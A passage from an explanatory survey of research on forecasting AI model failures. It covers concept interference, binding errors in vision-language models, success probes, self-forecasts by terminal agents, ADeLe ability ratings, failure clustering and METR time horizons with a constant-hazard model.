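However, any error in x₂ also affects s, and the effect grows with the overlap. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from a real model.

| | Nearly perpendicular pair | Overlapping pair |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second direction | (0.10, 0.995) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Cosine ρ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| x₁ when both strengths are 1 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
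| Error in s if x₂ is off by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Overlap should do the most harm on tasks that combine two concepts, because they need both strengths at once. Such combinations may be rare in training. If two unrelated concepts each occur in one text in 1,000, they occur together in only one in a million, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes this pattern in toy models, where concepts seem to overlap mainly when they rarely occur together.

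### Forecasting failed combinations from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. The ICML machine-learning conference lists the work under the title *Lossy Superposition*. To predict whether a model can name the capital of Spain in Spanish, for example, they don't need the Spanish question. They record the model's internal numbers for the English question and for unrelated Spanish texts, then measure how much the resulting directions overlap. Their score, compositional interference, is

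CI = max over i of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i,

where S is the set of relevant directions and aᵢ is one of them. For a single pair, this is half the cosine, so the pairs in the illustration would score 0.05 and 0.40. The higher the score, the likelier the model should be to fail.

They tested the method in three settings. In the first, they trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN, an artificial language with commands such as "jump twice". The second used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born, and the third used facts in ten languages other than English. For the two-step questions, they kept only cases where the model had answered each part correctly on its own. Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78% of the combined questions.

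Lu and colleagues measured accuracy by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. If you check combinations from the highest score to the lowest and note, at each failure, the share of those checked so far that have failed, PR-AUC is roughly the average of these shares. A random order gives about the model's overall failure rate, and a perfect order gives 1.

| Setting | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
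|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, largest gain | small transformer | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, largest gain | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, smallest gain | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |

The score therefore helps to find failures, but it only weakly predicts whether an individual answer is correct. On Llama's two-step questions, its correlation with correctness was only −0.21. Across two other models and ten languages, it beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations, all except Qwen2.5-14B in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which had a lot of Chinese training data, retrieves some facts directly in Chinese and so doesn't need to combine anything. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation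 after seeing the result.

The method also requires some preparation. Lu and colleagues had to test some combinations first, because they chose which layer to read by checking predictions against a 10% sample of the combined questions. They also had to subtract the average of each group of similar prompts, because otherwise the prompt's format dominated the angles. Without this correction, the relationship on Llama's two-step questions reversed, and higher interference went with more correct answers.

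The evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. Angles may also be an incomplete measure of interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that researchers measure it almost entirely through geometry, although its actual effect may be small even where directions overlap.

### Which feature belongs to which object

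A similar idea from psychology predicts failures that anyone can test without access to a model's internal numbers. To describe a red square next to a blue circle, a viewer has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they sometimes report objects that aren't there, such as a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

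Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, predicted that models would make the same errors when objects share features. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a Gemini model, all of which have since been superseded. The models found a green circle among red circles every time, with up to 50 distractors. They did much worse at finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target. Their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, because it had no effect on the first task.

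Campbell and colleagues varied the risk of confusion directly by changing the number of what they call feature triplets in a scene. A triplet is three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. If the yellow triangle becomes a yellow circle, the picture still has three objects but no triplet. The models made the most errors when describing scenes with the most triplets.

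This method works on any model that accepts images, but the test has two weaknesses. The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes appeared, so scenes with many triplets may also have been harder because their objects looked more alike. They also counted all kinds of errors together, so the results don't show how many were the predicted mix-ups.

Another experiment gives some support for the proposed cause. In a visual analogy task, the models compared pairs of objects shown either in one image or in separate images. With separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy in listing all the objects' features rose from 85% to 100%, and its accuracy on the analogies rose from 91% to 99%. At least some of its apparent reasoning errors were therefore errors in processing the image.

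Later work has looked for the cause inside the models. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) links binding to superposition and proposes that a model may confuse objects if the same neuron responds to both "red" and "square". Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models tell objects apart using a kind of index based on position, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes artificial vision models as markedly worse at binding than the brain, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025. Those studies provide little evidence about a current agent whose harness lets it crop an image and inspect one object at a time.

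### Reading the chance of success before the answer

Researchers can also forecast failure without a theory of its cause. A probe is a kind of assessor, a small statistical model that takes another model's internal numbers as input instead of a description of the task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether it would solve a mathematics or coding problem.

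They first had each model attempt thousands of problems and recorded which it solved. They then took the list of numbers h at one of the last tokens of the prompt and fitted a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum w·h would be high for problems the model solved and low for the others. A standard formula turns the sum into a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

For comparison, they trained similar predictors on the number of words in the question and on the words themselves, with more weight on words that were rare in other questions. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

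| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, mathematics | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning, mathematics | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, mathematics | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

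The probe usually predicted success best. However, the words of a coding problem predicted the DeepSeek model's success slightly better than the probe did, and for one small Qwen model, even the length of a mathematics question was a better predictor than the probe.

The probes became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, which is a problem for forecasts about current models. This is possibly because success then depends more on steps the model has not yet written. The model also fails less often, which leaves fewer failures to learn from. A more flexible probe that doesn't rely on a weighted sum brought the AUROC at high reasoning back to 0.76, but it was worse than the simple probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain that simple probes can miss information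 because, when concepts overlap, a network may store one as a direction that no weighted sum can read out properly.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared problem difficulty for models and for people, using competition problems whose human difficulty was known from students' results. Probes could recover both kinds of difficulty from the same internal states, but they recovered human difficulty more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Even so, the probe for the model's success rate predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between human difficulty and difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

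The model also wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, including problems it solved reliably. A long chain of thought is therefore a poor predictor of failure.

The forecasts are accurate enough to save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning level for each question in a mathematics benchmark. Their choices matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option and cost about 70% less. However, they trained a separate probe for each option and did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code.

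*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reads the model's internal states while the model produces its answer. This could add information from the reasoning itself, but the forecast is only available after the model has started the task.

### Asking the model

Asking a model for its chance of success takes less work than training a probe and works with commercial systems. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested this in *Blind Spots* (October 2026) on agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They gave each model only the task description, asked five times for a probability of success, and averaged the answers. They then let the model attempt each task 32 times to estimate its actual success rate.

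The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each forecast below is the actual success rate plus the average overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report.

| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench: actual | Terminal-Bench: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

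All three models were overconfident. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal tasks. That training raised its success rate on TBLite by 13 points but slightly lowered its forecast of its own success. On one task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

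Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, and the smaller models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Forecasting GLM-5.2's average success rate of 73% for every task would score 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Subtracting 13 percentage points from each of GLM-5.2's forecasts would correct its average overconfidence but only lower its score to about 0.19, so its forecasts contained very little information about which tasks it would fail.

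The prompt also did not describe the harness, although GLM-5.2's success rate on TBLite ranged from 73% to 84% across four harnesses. A single forecast can't be right for all of them. The study covers only three models, and GLM-5.2 is a strong open model but not the strongest available, so the results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra, for example, would forecast its own success.

### From a forecast to a recipe

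A signal can forecast failure without explaining it. If a probe gives the model a 20% chance of solving a problem, the user has a reason to check the answer but doesn't know what makes the problem hard. The probe might be responding to the number of steps, an unfamiliar topic, or something that happened to coincide with failure in the problems it was trained on. The model's own stated probability of success has the same limitation.

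Neither method therefore shows how to write new tasks that a model will fail. A developer could write thousands of problems and keep those with the lowest predicted chance of success, but someone would still have to work out what those problems have in common.

The interference score comes closer to a procedure for finding failures. With 1,000 facts and ten languages, a developer could score all 10,000 combinations and translate only the questions most likely to cause errors. The score also offers a possible explanation, that overlap between directions causes the failures, but Lu and colleagues have not shown this. A stronger test would be to move two overlapping directions apart without changing anything else in the model, and see whether the model then combines the concepts correctly.

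One of their experiments suggests that overlap is only part of the explanation. They trained 75 small models on the same SCAN data from different random starting points, then used each model's interference scores to predict the failures of all the others. If failures depended mainly on a model's particular geometry, its own scores should have been by far the best predictor. They did better than chance, but on average about 33 of the other 74 models' scores were better predictors. Much of what makes a combination hard may therefore come from the training data or the task, which all the models shared.

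Of these methods, only the binding account predicts failures from the task itself. Given two scenes with the same number of objects but different numbers of triplets, it predicts which one a model will describe less accurately, and even which nonexistent objects the model may report. It doesn't predict how large the difference in accuracy will be. It also assumes that the model processes the whole scene at once, so a forecaster needs to know whether the harness lets the model look at the objects separately.

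## Predictions from the abilities that a task demands

A method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, relies on features that any written task has, whereas the number of confusable objects in a picture doesn't help predict how a model will handle a legal question. ADeLe rates how much of each of 18 abilities a task requires, estimates how much of each a model has, and predicts failure where the requirement exceeds the ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published the final version of the paper under the same title in April 2026.

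### Rating the task

Eleven of the 18 scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover what can make a task harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the task has appeared on the internet or in textbooks, so if the rating is low, the model may simply remember the answer. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten simple additions that must all be right require no more mathematical ability than one, but they give more chances for a mistake. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

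Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example tasks per level. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues relate the levels to how rare an ability is among people. A group of 10 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can solve a level 1 task, and the group has to be ten times as large for each further level. If people succeed or fail independently, about one person in four can solve a task at level 1, one in 34 at level 2, and one in 334 at level 3. In practice, the rater chooses a level by comparing the task with the rubric's descriptions and examples, not by counting how many people can solve it.

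The rater is usually GPT-4o. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus over several rounds. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good, the five people averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. GPT-4o and the people still disagreed widely on some questions. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the people gave 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave 4.

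Zhou and colleagues found little sign that GPT-4o's ratings reflect its own weaknesses, although it was also one of the models tested and its results were the easiest to predict. Its results were still the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, and the size of GPT-4o's disagreements with the human consensus was almost unrelated to whether it answered the question correctly.

### Measuring the model

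To measure a model's abilities, the researchers have it answer all the questions and then look at one scale at a time. For each level of, say, natural science knowledge, they keep only the questions on which no other rating is higher, so that this ability is probably the main obstacle. They then fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level. A curve of this kind, called logistic, has the form

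P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where d is the demand, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the ability. When the demand equals the ability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model gets about half the questions at level 4 right, provided nothing else about them is harder.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the 3,785 selected questions correctly. Adding many copies of the 699 level-5 questions to the test would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. This stability is the main advantage of measuring ability over taking an average score, which depends on how many hard questions a test contains.

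Ability estimates above 5 are less certain. No question is rated higher than 5+, so the researchers add an artificial data point with no successes at level 20 to make the curve fall. If a model still answers many level 5 questions correctly, its estimate depends partly on that added point.

The same kind of curve is standard in item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who took different tests. The method starts from a table of who answered which question correctly and estimates every person's ability and every question's difficulty together. This limits its use for predicting AI failures, because a new question has no difficulty estimate until somebody has answered it, and adding test-takers can change all the estimates. ADeLe takes difficulty from the rubrics and uses the results of only one model. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, also calculates difficulty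 from a list of demands, so it can handle new questions, but it gives each test-taker a single ability instead of a profile.

### From a profile to a forecast

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a simplified example that uses four abilities instead of 18. A model with ability levels (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a task that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities but falls two levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail for lack of the second ability. They add that a forecaster can consider what would happen if the model had more of that ability or the task demanded less of it.

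Turning this comparison into a probability is harder than it looks in the example. In one version, the researchers put each difference between ability and demand into the logistic formula with k = 1, which gives the following probabilities.

| | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance of success on this ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
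| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

They then combine the chances p₁ to pₙ into a generalised mean:

S = ((p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + pₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

With r = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As r falls, the lowest value counts for more, and r = 0 stands for the geometric mean. For the four abilities in the example, leaving out the term for guessing, the formula gives 67% with r = 1, 57% with r = 0.25 and 52% with r = 0. All three results are above 50%, which contradicts the prediction of failure. To predict failure clearly, a forecaster has to assume that one missing ability is enough to cause it, and use the lowest of the four chances, 12%. With 18 abilities, a single shortfall would affect the average even less.

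In tests on the 15 models, r = 0.25 gave the best ranking of successes and failures, with an average AUROC of 0.757, but its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The formula can rank tasks fairly well because a shortfall still lowers a task's score relative to others, even when the score is too high.

The main forecasts therefore come from an assessor that does not use the ability profile. It is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that sort questions by thresholds such as "logical reasoning above 3". It takes the 18 ratings and unguessability as inputs and learns from one model's past results how they relate to success. Because the forecasts don't use the profile, their accuracy doesn't show that the profile's explanation is right.

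### How well the assessor predicted

Most assessors built before ADeLe relied on the wording of questions. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small language model learned to predict a larger one's results and correctly predicted nearly half of its failures. Such assessors generally do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because they learn to rely on words and formats that were associated with success only in the training questions.

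Zhou and colleagues tested their assessor on 15 models, all now out of date, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They first held back questions at random, so the assessor had already learned from similar ones, then held back entire tasks, and finally entire benchmarks. They compared the assessor with a random forest that used averaged numerical representations of the words in each question, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained to predict success from the question. For the *Nature* version they also tried simpler sets of ratings. The table gives average AUROC, with more weight on models that answered more questions correctly.

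| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
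| Averaged word representations | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reading the question | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The first row comes from the 2025 preprint. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, so the result barely changed during peer review. The captions of two tables in the supplement seem to swap the last two figures.

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama predictor was as good as the assessor, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop once the ratings existed. The advantage of the ratings appears on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, the predictor that used word representations had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.398, so words associated with success in the training benchmarks tended to be associated with failure in the new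 ones.

The assessor was also well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the trained Llama. But good calibration alone is easy to achieve on familiar tasks, where the single rating of overall difficulty had a gap of only about 0.1 points.

That single rating is probably the most informative comparison in the study. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. Forecasts based on this rating scored 0.699 on new benchmarks, slightly above the trained Llama and less than 0.05 below the full set of ratings. Guessing scores 0.5, so the single rating achieved about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that the 18 rubrics did. The rubrics improved the forecast, but most of what transferred to new benchmarks was a general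 sense of which questions are hard.

Much of the rest came from features that have little to do with ability. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that popular benchmarks mix the skills they claim to measure with question format, length and familiarity. An assessor can therefore be right because a question has four options rather than because the model lacks an ability.

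### The claim of 88% accuracy

Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* claims that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure almost certainly isn't an accuracy. It seems to be the assessor's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B in the preprint, and 0.881 for GPT-4o in the *Nature* supplement.

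An accuracy of 88% would mean that 88 of 100 predictions were right, whereas AUROC measures only how well the assessor ranks successes above failures. For example, GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have an accuracy of 71.3% but an AUROC of 0.5.

The figure also doesn't apply to new tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-405B's was 0.843 and 0.818. These were among the most predictable of the 15 models.

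### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

Forecasts got much worse on new benchmarks for models that write a chain of thought. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. For five other reasoning models, including small ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, the AUROC on new benchmarks was between 0.676 and 0.728.

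Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for weaker forecasts on unfamiliar material. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may contain combinations that were not in the assessor's training data. The benchmarks also have too few extremely hard questions, and the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so the assessor has few clear failures to learn from.

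Gaps in coverage and a shortage of hard questions are both plausible causes, but neither fully explains why predictions suffered most for reasoning models. The gaps were the same for all 15 models. The shortage of hard questions should matter less for a weak reasoning model, yet the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which answered only 55.5% of the questions correctly, had the lowest AUROC of the six reasoning models, at 0.676. Two Llama models without reasoning training, which answered 46.3% and 64.5% correctly, had AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.804.

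On new benchmarks, the full set of ratings predicted the results of reasoning models barely better than the single difficulty rating did. In a simple average over the six reasoning models, the full set scored 0.70 and the difficulty rating 0.69. For the nine models that don't reason at length, the averages were 0.77 and 0.68.

One possible reason is that training in reasoning improves performance on some kinds of task much more than others. Two questions with the same ratings would then differ in difficulty for such a model if only one resembled its training problems. Zhou and colleagues also found that the most useful ratings for the DeepSeek models differed considerably from those for the OpenAI and Llama families. The probes described earlier, which read a model's internal numbers, also did worse as reasoning grew longer. Because most leading systems now reason before they answer, 0.70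 is probably a better guide than 0.84 to how well such an assessor would do on them, until somebody repeats the test with current models.

### Objections to the rubrics

Most of the scales come from research on people and animals, and a language model's abilities might not divide in the same way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about machines, and they left these out. They defend their scales mainly on the grounds that the ratings predict results and are understandable to people. The failure of Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning goals from education research, partly supports them because it shows that not every human classification works equally well. But the single rating of difficulty did better than Bloom's taxonomy without dividing abilities at all. On new benchmarks, six of the ratings also did about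 as well as the full set, although the researchers had picked those six using the same data.

A more serious objection is that the method describes how difficult a task is without identifying what goes wrong. If a model usually fails at level 4 of logical reasoning, its ability on that scale is below 4 by definition, so saying that it fails because its ability is too low nearly repeats the observation. The claim does predict that the model will also struggle with new, unrelated problems at the same level, but it doesn't explain why the model's reasoning breaks down there. Theories about word probability or the number of layers try to explain this.

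This kind of explanation can help account for the dispute over whether language models can reason. Zhou and colleagues rated 12 benchmarks that researchers had used to argue one side or the other. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. On the scales for logical and quantitative reasoning, the easy problems mostly rate around 3, while more of the hard ones rate 4, close to the point where this model's success falls most steeply. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that this resolves the debate, because the contradictory claims came from tests that demanded different levels of the same abilities. The explanation fits the two scores well, but the researchers gave it after they knew the scores.

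The lack of a mechanism also limits which failures the method can find. Zhou and colleagues point out that two very similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently. The same is probably true of many matched pairs. Deciding whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash requires little knowledge or reasoning by human standards, so its ratings should be low and the assessor should predict success. The method can therefore miss surprising failures on easy tasks, which make AI systems hard to trust.

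A third objection is that the rubrics apply only to text, and very few of the questions require a model to act over several steps or respond to a changing situation. Only about 300 questions are useful for measuring how well a model understands other minds. For an agent, the harness can also change what the task demands. A problem rated 4 for quantitative reasoning may require much less of it from a model that can run a calculation, so someone would have to decide whether to rate the whole problem or only the part left to the model.

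The researchers want to address these gaps by extending the method. They propose a second rubric that would spread tasks now rated 5+ over levels 5 to 10+ without changing the older ratings. They also want to add harder and purer questions, scales for navigation, images and robotics, and agent tasks. On the project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, they invite others to contribute benchmarks and results. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author is especially hopeful about scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

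The 2026 version mostly added evidence about the existing scales, including the simpler ratings in the table, the 12 reasoning benchmarks and the trials with other raters. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739 when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater and 0.714 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. The additions don't show how well the method forecasts the results of an agent that works with tools.

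Within those limits, ADeLe gives developers more guidance than most predictions do on how to construct tasks that a model will probably fail or pass. A developer can choose an ability and write two groups of tasks that are alike except that one demands more of the ability than the model has and the other demands less. The model's curve then gives an expected success rate for each group. Running the model on these matched tasks would also be the best test of the explanation. If the success rate fell by about as much as the curve predicts when only one demand increased, the ability would be more than a summary of past scores.

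### Inferring failures from similar models

A forecaster can predict failures without a theory of the task by looking at what other models got wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected results for 18 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks. It kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed and grouped them mainly by which models failed them, and to a small extent by their wording.

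The combined method produced 25 groups, most of which mixed questions from different benchmarks. For example, it grouped some science questions with school mathematics because the same models had failed both. Grouping by wording alone produced less varied groups and left 45% of the questions unassigned, compared with 3% for the combined method.

To test whether the groups predict anything, Saban removed one model at a time and formed the groups again using the others. He then predicted whether the removed model would fail more than half of the questions in each group. Predictions based on the most similar model reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the five most similar models and 0.74 for a majority vote of all models.

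The 0.88 is not comparable with ADeLe's figures because it is for forecasts about groups of questions. A group forecast averages out the unpredictable part of single answers, and it doesn't show which questions within the group the model will fail. Leading models were also easier to predict than the average suggests. Saban lists 836 of the 1,253 questions as universal failures, so leading models often failed the same questions. The five-neighbour method scored at least 0.947 for the six models he tested himself, but only 0.51 for Yi-34B, an older model with many missing results.

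The approach also requires that someone has already tried similar tasks on other models, and that the new model has answered enough questions to show which of those models it resembles. A model stronger than all its predecessors has no close match, and Saban cites earlier work in which predictions from similarity got worse for stronger models. He treats this as a limitation of his own method too, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants to know where the next system will fail.

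The groups don't explain why models fail either. GPT-5.4 labeled each group from five typical questions, and a label may describe what the questions have in common without identifying what causes the failures. Saban also had GPT-5.4 write new questions for the groups, and 1,203 of 2,424 passed his checks. This begins to resemble a recipe for writing questions that models fail, but a researcher would still have to show that models fail the new questions in the same pattern as the old ones.

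The groups are useful for finding a new model's weak spots with few questions. With 50 questions spread over the groups, the estimated order of the model's weakest groups had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for 50 questions spread over the six benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 chosen at random. With 100 questions, spreading them over the groups was no better than spreading them over the benchmarks.

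### Forecasting a score from a description

The least demanding approach needs neither ratings nor results for individual questions. A forecaster estimates a model's average score from descriptions of the model and the benchmark. PRECOG, a 2025 project, applies this idea to written benchmark descriptions. Such a forecast could help a developer decide whether a benchmark is worth building, since one that all models will pass or all will fail provides little information.

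ADeLe predicts success on individual questions, whereas this method predicts only an average. Even a perfect forecast of the average gives every question the same chance of success. To separate likely failures from likely successes, the forecaster would need descriptions of smaller groups of questions and would have to know beforehand which differences between them affect the model's performance.

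## Predictions from the length of a task and the number of its steps

One of ADeLe's scales, volume, rises with the time a competent person needs for a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses that time alone to predict success. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it can't undo. This suggests that adding more of the same kind of work to a task can make a system fail it. Task length can also predict how much the success rate should fall.

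### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in 2025. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains, they used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by how long people took to solve it. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results. The curve has the form

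P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is the steepness. This is the logistic curve from the ADeLe section with the logarithm of time in place of the demand. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which corresponds to a b of about 1. These are minutes of human work, and the agent itself may take more or less time.

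In the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the strongest models have reached the limit of what the test can measure.

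The tasks also differ from much real work. Kwa and colleagues point out that a program can score every task, and that the agent has few limits on resources and doesn't have to deal with other agents. Ord adds that human time can't explain all differences in difficulty, because models fail some tasks that people do in seconds and quickly finish calculations that would take people a very long time. A 16-hour horizon therefore means about 50% success on 16-hour tasks like METR's, and a model with that horizon may still fail at something as quick for people as reading a clock.

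### A constant chance of failing

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked why an agent that can do an 8-hour task would fail at a 16-hour one, which might be two 8-hour tasks in a row. He found a possible answer in survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time or work, given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that this rate stays constant.

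Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through one hour's worth of work. If the second hour is equally risky, and the agent has to get through both, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For four hours, it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In general,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h) = exp(−ln 2 · t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life.

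The formula predicts how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to be more reliable. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

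Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence about why agents fail. One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed and agents rarely recover from mistakes. He presented this as a first approximation and called for a formal comparison with other curves.

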